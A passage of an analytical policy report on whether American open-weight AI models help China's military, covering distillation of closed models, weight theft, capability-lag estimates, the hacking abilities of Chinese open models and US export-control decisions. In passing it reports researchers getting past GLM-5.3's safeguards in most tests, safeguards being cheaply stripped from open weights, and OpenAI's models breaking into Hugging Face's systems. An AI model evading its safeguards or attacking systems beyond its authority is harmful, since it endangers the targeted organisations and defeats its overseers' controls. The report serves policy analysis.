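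CNAS argues more convincingly that distillation must benefit these companies. It describes them as technically able, well funded and competing in one of China's harshest markets, so if distillation didn't help them, using it would be "a remarkable strategic error". CNAS adds that China's market for expert-written training data is underdeveloped and that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts".

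But at an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, Alibaba's alleged campaign would have cost about $1.4 million to $3.6 million, and DeepSeek's recorded use of Claude less than $20,000. A large company would pay that for even a modest improvement in coding. So the campaigns show that distillation helps, but they are poor evidence that Chinese progress mostly depends on it.

Interconnected's June 2026 article *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* attributed the differences between companies to their access to data. It said that independent start-ups are desperate for good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. It also noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies. The charge against Alibaba became public the same month and was bigger than the other three combined. If Anthropic is right, a company with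 plenty of its own data still wanted Claude's answers, though it may have needed them less.

Outsiders can't easily measure how much distillation has helped Chinese models. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, but according to CNAS, they have neither the model nor the data, and a full-scale test would now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and less well on abstract puzzles. Distillation might cause this, because coding skill is easier to extract, but so might a company's decision to use scarce computing power for skills that customers pay for.

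*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung 2026) describes a study in which researchers led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max that identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 that named OpenAI as its creator. These answers are evidence that text from American models got into the training data, but the text could have come from public web pages, as DeepSeek maintains.

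On this evidence, distillation probably shortened the gap by some months for some companies and some skills, and nobody outside those companies can say how many. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly accepts that answers from frontier models give a student model an excellent start at reasoning, but denies that losing them would massively hamper Chinese laboratories. The House committees' "much" may prove right for a particular model, but as a general statement about Chinese AI it goes further than the public evidence supports.

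### Military researchers as distillers

The PLA can copy closed models itself, without waiting for Chinese companies to do it. Cheung found a paper by members of a PLA unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train a series of smaller models to summarise computer code. They reported no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between a smaller model's summaries and GPT-3.5's.

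In another project, researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They collected eight answers to each question from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They wrote that training their own model on the resulting answers "greatly" improved it.

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3.5 or InstructGPT. These papers are the most direct evidence against premise 4, because they show Chinese security researchers getting useful abilities out of closed American models. But those abilities were narrow. A small model can summarise code as well as GPT-3.5 without being able to translate, write essays or answer questions about history, as GPT-3.5 could.

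Cheung warns that Chinese journals often publish work one or two years after the experiments, so the papers show only what researchers were doing with the models of 2023 and 2024. Reuters found similar examples in its review of military papers and patents, but it worked with the Jamestown Foundation, where Cheung is based, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The two accounts probably use many of the same documents. Cheung judges that distillation's role in Chinese AI "is not decisive, but it is problematic".

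### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights would give China far more than distillation can. A military could run the stolen model privately, fine-tune it immediately and calculate its full output probabilities for further distillation. Mahmood quotes Anthropic's chief information security officer as saying that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file", which contains the weights.

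The best-known theft case involved confidential documents rather than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 Ding took more than two thousand pages, including material on how Google runs its AI data centres. Ding boasted in a Chinese chat group that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Documents like these could help a company train its own models faster, but someone would still have to build the data centre and train the models.

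The case shows that a determined insider can carry secrets out of a very large company, and an insider with different access might have taken model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack a laboratory's weights. It defines five levels of security, from one that can probably stop amateurs to one that could stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It concludes that protection against such states would take much more investment over several years, so a model that is closed to customers can still be within reach of a foreign intelligence service.

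It is much less clear whether any service has taken a frontier model's weights. Mahmood told the committee that insiders believe states "regularly" steal them. His source was a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which relied on unnamed people, and he gave no specific case. The LLaMA 1 leak is a confirmed loss of weights, but Meta had already sent those weights to outside researchers.

The scale of distillation is a small reason to doubt that Chinese companies have such weights. A company with Claude's weights would not need to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through accounts that Anthropic could close at any time. This is little evidence about whether the Chinese state has them, though. An intelligence agency that had stolen a model might well keep it from commercial companies, since a public product too similar to the stolen model could expose the theft.

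### Do leaks defeat the case for closure?

Critics of premise 4 often argue that keeping models closed is pointless because closed models leak anyway. That follows only if a leak gives an adversary about as much as a download would, and about as soon.

| | Open release | Distillation | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the copy | Complete | Partial, and best in the skills the copier asks about | Complete, if the thief gets all the files |
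| Delay | Hours | Weeks or months to collect answers and train a student | Unpredictable: almost none after a success, but an attempt may take years or fail |
| Cost to the copier | Computers to run the model | The answers, a capable student model and further training | A spying operation, then computers to run the model |
| Can the developer respond? | Hardly, once others have copies | Yes, by closing accounts or changing answers, but it cannot recall answers already collected | Yes before the theft, hardly afterwards |

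Distilling a model captures less of its ability than downloading it and takes longer, though the gap in ability may be shrinking. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected tests, which would mean that test scores exaggerate what the PLA gains from a distilled model. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and gave the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example. If Lebovic was right, the gap can close in the skills that worry governments most.

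A developer's ability to respond is also less reassuring in practice than it looks in the table. Anthropic spotted MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and in February it announced better detection and stricter account checks. But the alleged Alibaba campaign, the largest Anthropic had seen, began two months later and lasted more than six weeks.

Suppose, with invented scores again, that a new American model scores 80 on a military task and the best Chinese model made without copying it scores 65. Five months later, a Chinese company finishes a distilled model that scores 74. If the American developer had published its weights on the first day, the PLA would have had a model 15 points better for those five months and 6 points better after that. Both gains would be zero if distillation were as fast and effective as a download. A one-in-five chance that spies steal the weights on the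 first day would reduce the average gain from publication during those five months only from 15 points to 12.

Real estimates of the delay are similar. According to Uren, the UK's AISI found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. After K3, Lambert put the gap at three to five months. These estimates cover everything Chinese developers do to catch up, including distillation, so they are a reasonable guide to how long keeping a frontier model closed delays them. Lambert supports open models but thinks the delay is worth having. He calls it an "incredibly safe equilibrium" for the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones match them.

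Both positions in the dispute over distillation weaken the argument against open release. If the House committees are right that Chinese progress rests largely on extraction, Chinese developers can already copy much of what closed models can do, and premise 4 is weak. If Ball and Lambert are right, closing models protects more of their abilities from copying, but Chinese developers can build strong models anyway, which weakens premise 3. Either way, the PLA ends up with a capable model, so the argument has to rest on how long the PLA waits and how much worse its model is in the meantime.

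Keeping Llama closed would have delayed ChatBIT and the other military projects built on it only briefly. LLaMA-13B was never a frontier model. A team without its weights could have trained a Chinese model such as ChatGLM-6B on answers from GPT-3.5, a closed model stronger than LLaMA-13B, much as the PLA unit did for code summaries. The result might have been clumsier, but closing Llama would have withheld little that GPT-3.5 was not already supplying.

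To withhold more, a company would have to restrict access to its models' answers as well as their weights. The Commerce Department's restrictions of June 2026 came close to testing this. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China might use Anthropic's newest models, even though Anthropic had never published the weights and did not sell access in China. Anthropic responded to the restrictions by switching the models off for everyone, including its American customers, for almost three weeks.

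## Would the release of a much stronger open model change the answer?

In November 2024, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that ChatBIT did little harm, because China had largely caught up with models of GPT-4's generation, but that Meta's future models could do much more. Meta had by then committed to publishing better models indefinitely, including systems with human-level general intelligence. The foundation warned that once such a model had serious military uses, publishing it would let China "leap-frog to the state of the art overnight".

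This argument depends on how far the released model is ahead of Chinese ones and whether the PLA could use the extra capability, so ChatBIT's weakness does not refute it. The foundation expected the American lead to grow if Washington closed the gaps in its enforcement of export controls. It reasoned that each major increase in the scale of models takes about two years and thousands of the latest chips, which the controls were keeping from China.

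### Has the American lead grown?

Researchers usually measure the lead in months. They take a Chinese or open-weight model, find when a leading American or closed model first performed as well, and count the months in between.

Epoch AI has published several such estimates. One from 2024, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites, varied widely with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the later ones, including a May 2026 estimate that open models were on average 8 points behind closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Eight points is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

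The seven-month average that Mahmood gave the Select Committee also comes from Epoch, but it compares Chinese models with American ones and goes back to 2023. Early in that period the best open models were often American, so Chinese models could be further behind than open ones. By 2026 the leading open models were Chinese, so the two comparisons were nearly the same.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with no security training and others for a specialist with ten years' experience. It also tested the models in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on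 the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

The US government's testers are at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In November 2025 CAISI had judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model so far, though still behind the American leaders. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from many tests on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

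*odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)*

If the weaker model solves 20% of a set of tasks, its odds of solving a task are 1 to 4. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4, so it solves about 71%. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from December 2025, in overall ability and matched Opus 4.6 in hacking.

Two more recent estimates use other methods. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that rates models by how long the hacking tasks they can do would take a human. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking version of Epoch's index to rate GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had announced in August.

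| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues | Open and closed models, by task | 5–22 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, on average | About 3 |
| 2026 | Lyptus, in The Decoder | Open and closed models, hacking | 5.7 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | 6 |
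| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 |

Closed models' lead over open ones, measured in months, has not clearly grown. AISI's results are the best guide to the trend in hacking ability because it ran similar tests earlier. The lead it measured fell from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in its later tests. Barry's higher figure comes from a different index, so it doesn't show that the lead grew again after July.

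A lag in months can hide a growing gap in ability, however. According to Lyptus, the length of hacking task that the best models can handle has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. If both groups of models improve at the same rate,

*ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)*

With a lag of 5.7 months, the leading model could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long at the slower rate and twice as long at the faster one. So the foundation's forecast may have been partly right about the gap in ability, even though it looks wrong when the gap is measured in months. Remler (2026) reports in *Red Lines*, a study for CNAS, that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie conceded in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Remler also thinks that chip controls have held Chinese developers back and that distillation has made up some of the difference.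 If so, the controls may have worked much as the foundation expected, but distillation partly offset them.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. These are some of CAISI's scores for two Chinese open models and for Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations.

| Task | GLM-5.2 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Mythos Preview (%) |
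|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | No score | 57.2 |

All three models get nearly all the science questions right, so that test is too easy to show much difference between them. CAISI has never published the program-rewriting test, so developers can't have trained on its answers. Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high on that test as either Chinese model. People could cite different rows of the table to argue that China has caught up or that it is far behind.

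### Three possible American releases

If an American company publishes a model no stronger than the best Chinese open model, it saves the PLA no time, because the PLA already has one at least as good. A model that Chinese developers would need six months to match saves the PLA up to six months.

The July 2026 tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 allow the same comparison for ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ten runs of K3 on The Last Ones, a 32-step task. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On this one task, the uplift from a hypothetical American release would be its result minus K3's.

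| If an American company had published a model as good as | Average step | Best Chinese open model | Direct uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 17 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 17 | None |
| The best closed American models | 28.5 | 17 | 11.5 steps |

Based on the lags above, K3's developers might have closed that last gap in about half a year, but nobody measured K3's lag on this test directly.

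A release that only equals the best Chinese model overall might still help a military, because two models with the same average may have different strengths and it could use whichever is better for each job. The new model might be better at reading English technical documents, for example. Chinese developers could also study the published weights or use them for distillation. These benefits are probably small compared with gaining six months of frontier ability.

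The foundation's word "overnight" fits the third release, at least for running the model. Staying at the frontier would be harder, because Chinese developers would get the finished weights without the American company's training data, software or chips, and would have to match the next American model themselves. They could train the published model further, which would give them a better starting point than they had before, but nobody has shown how much of a six-month lead they could keep that way.

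A single release therefore saves the PLA up to six months, but only once. If American companies published every frontier model on the day it launched, the PLA would have models six months better than it otherwise would for as long as the practice continued. The foundation objected to something like this when it criticised Meta's open-ended commitment, and its argument is strong on this point.

No American company has released a much stronger open model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee found in November 2026 that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. By their account, then, a typical American open release in 2026 was a weaker model, of the kind that gives the PLA little or no direct uplift.

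Chinese companies may also have better models than they publish. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, who thought it "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". If the PLA can use such models, an American release would help it less than comparisons of public models suggest. Stamos offered no evidence that such models exist, though companies do sometimes hold models back, as Zhipu did when it let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights.

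### Hacking

Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu considered the model capable enough to justify delaying the release of its weights for two weeks while the company tested and strengthened the safeguards. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

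In late September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could turn a software flaw into a complete, working attack without human help. The researchers also used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits when releasing open ones looks reckless. But they also quote an assessment, published twelve days earlier, in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

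The House committees cite these findings. They add that someone with the weights can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and they conclude that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. A month before their report, Barry published an estimate of six to seven months.

The two results are compatible. Barry's index ranks GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of early 2026, from before Mythos Preview, while Fasano and colleagues compared it with Mythos Preview on one skill. A model trained intensively on finding flaws could match Mythos Preview at that but be worse at planning a long attack. The security company Irregular found some support for this in October. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage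 attack scenarios at least once, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Partial ability may be enough to do damage. Developers of open software often publish a security fix before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The House committees also describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees' account does not connect those breaches to the PLA, but the breaches are evidence that people use open models in real attacks.

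So a strong open model can help an attacker, though the ChatBIT paper never showed that one helps with intelligence work. The PLA can already download GLM-5.3, so an American model would have to be better than that to help it. Each time Zhipu or Moonshot publishes a stronger model, the American one would have to be better still.

Remler objects to judging the danger by which country has the better models. He argues that a Chinese system able to run an attack by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better, and that relative rankings make people complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He is right about the threat from Chinese models, but an American company deciding whether to publish its weights still has to ask what they would add to what adversaries already have.

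Keeping models closed doesn't entirely deny them to Chinese hackers either. Remler cites a case in which Anthropic caught a probable Chinese group using Claude for an almost fully automated hacking campaign. Anthropic could at least detect the campaign and intervene, whereas the same group could have used a downloaded model unobserved. Comparisons of test scores don't measure that advantage.

Defenders also benefit from downloadable models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Uren reports that the company then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own hardware and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

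China's intelligence chief seems to take the closed American models most seriously. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, describes an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He didn't allege that anyone had used them against China. A security minister has reasons to exaggerate foreign threats, but his choice of examples is consistent with the test results and suggests that his ministry would want the models' weights.

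### Intelligence, simulation and command

Other military work has no tests comparable to those for hacking. Remler expects the earliest benefits in slower, analytical jobs such as combining intelligence reports, drawing up lists of targets, tracking supplies and assessing damage after a strike. He gives the example of Iran in 2026, where the US military reportedly used Claude to help with targeting when it struck over 1,000 sites on the first day. If the report is accurate, a frontier model can matter in war, but it is unknown how many targets the same staff would have handled without it or with a model six months older.

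The Chinese evidence is mostly about intentions. Beihang University, which works closely with the PLA, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describes a military request for servers that could run Chinese models for a command system. Neither the patents nor the request shows that the resulting system worked, or that a better model would have improved it.

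Remler judges Chinese models good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning, largely from their scores on software tests. On one test, SWE-Bench Pro, the leading Chinese models got about 50%, compared with more than 55% for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Writing software and assessing a foreign army can both involve many steps and large amounts of text, but a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, while an analyst may not learn for years whether an assessment was right.

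CAISI's scores tentatively suggest that a chatbot that answers factual questions, as ChatBIT did, would probably gain little from Mythos Preview's weights, because GLM-5.2 already does nearly as well on difficult questions. A system that works through hundreds of documents and checks its own conclusions might gain much more, since the models' scores differ most on long tasks. The effect on simulation is even harder to judge, because the public accounts of NORINCO's and AVIC's work don't compare stronger and weaker language models.

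### What the weights don't supply

Large models need a lot of hardware. LLaMA-13B, at two bytes per weight, takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on one of the 32-gigabyte cards that the Armed Police group used. At one byte per weight, Zhipu's GLM-5, with 744 billion weights, would need 24 such cards just to store its weights, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need 88. Running either model also takes working memory. A national military can obtain that many cards, but most of the university groups that publish with the PLA would struggle to.

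The cost of running a model depends on the task. AISI estimated that running GLM-5.2 in its simulated network costs about $46 per 100 million tokens. At that rate, a PLA unit could have the model read a million foreign articles of 2,000 tokens each for about $920 a day. The real cost could be several times higher, because AISI's rate reflects the discount suppliers give when a model rereads the same text, and each article would be new. Even then, a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop the PLA from using the model to summarise news.

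Hacking and other long tasks can absorb far more. In the Lyptus study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million raised the length of task it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. More computing power can also make up for a weaker model through repetition. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, then over *n* independent attempts

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

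K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the best American model in seven of ten. At those rates, which are rough because each comes from only ten attempts, K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success and the American model would need two. However, the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, defenders might notice the first failed attempt and prevent another.

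Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the "bleeding-edge chips" and the vast amounts of data needed to develop a competitive frontier model. But in June 2026 David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months. If Hamal is right, the release of a frontier model would be worth more to China, because the weights result from training that Chinese companies can't easily repeat. The chip shortage would still limit how many copies of the model they could run. Remler cites an estimate that, without exports of advanced chips, the United States would have more than ten times China's computing capacity. Zhipu has described itself as "pushing every chip to its limit" just to serve its users.

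A downloaded model also contains none of the PLA's secret data. An officer who wants advice on moving a brigade needs current data on its vehicles, fuel and orders. The PLA has to collect that data, put it in usable form and connect it to the model, whichever country the model comes from. Some institutes are already doing this work, since AVIC's researchers reportedly trained their jamming system on classified combat logs.

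Remler lists further obstacles. Old military software is hard to connect to new models. Weapons have little spare power for running large models and need answers faster than a network can deliver them, and current AI performs poorly when signals are jammed or sensors are damaged. Commanders have to decide when to trust a model, what to do when it fails and who is responsible for its mistakes. He expects these organisational problems to slow adoption "regardless of raw capability scores", which comes close to saying that access to a better model isn't the main constraint for now. But he describes the obstacles as engineering and bureaucratic problems, not fundamental limits. Developers can already compress large models into smaller ones that keep most of the ability needed for a narrow task, and he thinks compressed Chinese models could plausibly run on military hardware in the field.

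How much these obstacles reduce the value of a six-month lead depends on how the PLA builds its systems. If it needs two years to approve a command tool built for one particular model, Chinese developers will have matched an American release long before the tool enters service. Hacking units can start sooner, since they can run a model on their own servers without connecting it to weapons or command networks. The PLA may also be learning to switch models quickly. In May 2026 it proposed running four families of Chinese models on an internal network. If the network works, staff could add a fifth without rebuilding the rest of the system.

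## Did the case lead the United States to restrict its own open models?

The US government did not restrict the publication of American models after the ChatBIT reports of November 2024. Some politicians cited the reports when they called for tighter export controls, but over the next nine months the Biden and Trump administrations both chose not to restrict open weights.

### Policy before the reports

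In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. It considered three policies: restricting such models, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting them. It chose monitoring, and its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later. The agency thought there was too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It added that a ban would make it harder to gather more evidence, since researchers and regulators learn about open models partly by using them.

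NTIA had also foreseen something like ChatBIT. It listed military uses that "countries of concern" might make of open models, including data processing, strategic decision-making, combat simulation and signal jamming, and noted that some foreign actors were already experimenting. The list covers most of what Cheung described four months later. But NTIA called the marginal risk to military research "unknown", and was equally unsure how far such countries would rely on open models instead of their own work. The November reports gave officials a named example of a risk they had already considered, but didn't show how much open models add to what those countries could do without them.

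Congress considered a tougher proposal, the ENFORCE Act. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and three colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Bill to Stop Adversaries from Gaining Access* (2024). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) says the bill would have let the Bureau of Industry and Security control exports of AI systems without requiring it to do so. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 3.

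### Export controls on a file that anyone can download

An ordinary export licence concerns a particular buyer. If a chip maker wants to sell to a company abroad, the Bureau can investigate that company, set conditions or refuse. When a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no particular buyer to investigate, because anyone in Beijing or Boston can download the same file and pass it on.

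American export rules have mostly avoided this problem by excluding published material. They generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. Meyer notes that open-source encryption software is not subject to export restrictions if it meets this condition.

To control open weights, the government would have to end that exclusion for AI models and treat the first upload as an export to every country. The developer would need a licence before publishing, and the Bureau could hardly grant one if it wanted to keep the model from China. Alternatively, the developer could check the identity of everyone who asked for the file and forbid them to share it. The early 2025 Just Security essay *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that such checks would destroy open access and that determined users would get round them through theft or intermediaries.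 Meta tried something similar with LLaMA 1, and the weights leaked in about a week.

A control also has to be in place before a model is released. The ChatBIT paper appeared a month after the committee's vote, when LLaMA 1 had been circulating for more than a year. Even if Congress had passed the ENFORCE Act the day it was introduced, the law would have come too late to keep LLaMA-13B from the ChatBIT team.

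### Who used the case, and for what?

Within days of the Reuters report, McCaul wrote on X that China's exploitation of "U.S. AI applications like Meta's Llama for military use" showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, which would "keep American AI out of China's hands". The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose leaders had co-sponsored the bill, also posted about the story on X.

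McCaul had described the bill differently in May. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024), he told his colleagues that it would allow controls on closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models". Llama was the best-known American example of what he called open-source models, so ChatBIT was an argument for the bill only if his assurance in May was wrong. Most likely, the bill left the decision to the Bureau, so McCaul could emphasize the bill's limits to one audience and the powers it granted to another. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

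Meta was helping US public bodies adopt Llama before the Reuters report, although the timing of its announcement made the policy look like a response. Meta's president of global affairs announced that US defence agencies and contractors could use Llama in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), published on 4 November, three days after the report. But Mark Zuckerberg had already mentioned the company's work with the federal government on Meta's earnings call of 30 October, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. Some contractors were also already adapting the model. Oracle was using it to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meyer doubted that Meta could have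 assembled so many partners in a couple of days.

The ChatBIT reports may have influenced the timing of the announcement. Zuckerberg's remark was about the government in general, not the armed forces. Meta had also commented for the Reuters story, so it knew the story was coming and could have chosen the date with that in mind. But at most, the reports affected when and how Meta announced a policy it had already prepared.

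Opponents of restriction also used the case. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, a November 2024 essay in the online national security law journal Just Security, argued that the use of Llama 1 was no threat because the model was "ancient by AI standards" and China had many domestic models as good as American ones or better. The essay warned that the ENFORCE Act could effectively stop American developers from releasing open-weight models. It argued that countries that could not afford to train their own models would then build on Chinese ones, and the United States would have handed its adversaries much of the world market "for free".

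The argument from the model's age doesn't apply to newer releases. The market argument is broader, but events have supported only part of it. Chinese open models won users around the world even though American companies were free to publish whatever they liked. A restriction would probably have sped up the shift to Chinese models.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made a different case for open models, apparently before the ChatBIT story. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* argues that the US military would itself benefit from them:

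- More companies could compete for defence contracts, since a small supplier could adapt an existing model without having to train one.
- The Pentagon could hire a different company to maintain a system later.
- It could run the model on its own secure computers and add classified data.
- It could have models adapted for specialised military jobs that large commercial developers neglect.

CSIS illustrates the second benefit with the US Army's new assault aircraft. The army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder did not fully meet the requirements for an open design, and chose one that provided all the technical data needed for maintenance. Software built on a closed model has the same drawback as the rejected bid, because only the developer can alter the weights.

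This argument is plausible, though CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and wants someone to measure the savings. Most of these benefits also require only that the Pentagon and its contractors have the weights, and a developer could in principle license weights to the US government without releasing them to the public. CSIS thinks closed developers are unlikely to let other suppliers modify their weights, which is probably true of a company's best models. The case for open publication is stronger for the first benefit, because small firms that have no defence contract yet could start work without asking permission.

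### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the government made the first major decision on model weights after the ChatBIT reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, extended controls on advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies could send these weights to users based in 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if the users took certain security measures. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence for most other destinations.

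The Bureau evidently thought the 2018 export law already allowed it to do this. McCaul's main argument for the ENFORCE Act had been that the Bureau lacked clear legal authority over AI systems.

The rule exempted published weights altogether. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that it did not "in any way inhibit" their publication. The Bureau gave these reasons:

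- It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers kept their technical advances to themselves.
- It thought that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". Small research groups could use them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the leading translation tools on them.

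It also cited NTIA's report and repeated the promise to keep watching for new risks.

The exemption made no practical difference to ChatBIT's base model. The rule of thumb used earlier, six operations per weight for each token of training text, shows how far the main open models were from the threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, the calculation counts only the 37 billion weights the model uses for each token.

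| Model | Approximate training operations | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 7.8 × 10²² | 0.08% |
| Llama 2, largest version | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |

Even without the exemption, the rule would not have controlled any Llama model that Meta had published by then. The Bureau had set the threshold to cover the next generation of models. It reasoned that controlling weaker ones would achieve nothing because they were already stored worldwide and available from foreign developers.

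### Was it inconsistent to exempt open models?

Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, largely to stop the Chinese military from developing advanced AI. The Bureau was concerned at the time that AI could speed up military decisions, improve planning and logistics, and aid electronic jamming, which are close to the uses Cheung later found for Llama. Yet a Chinese laboratory that downloads an American model gets the results of training on thousands of such chips without owning any. NTIA acknowledged in July 2024 that open weights could undercut the chip controls in this way.

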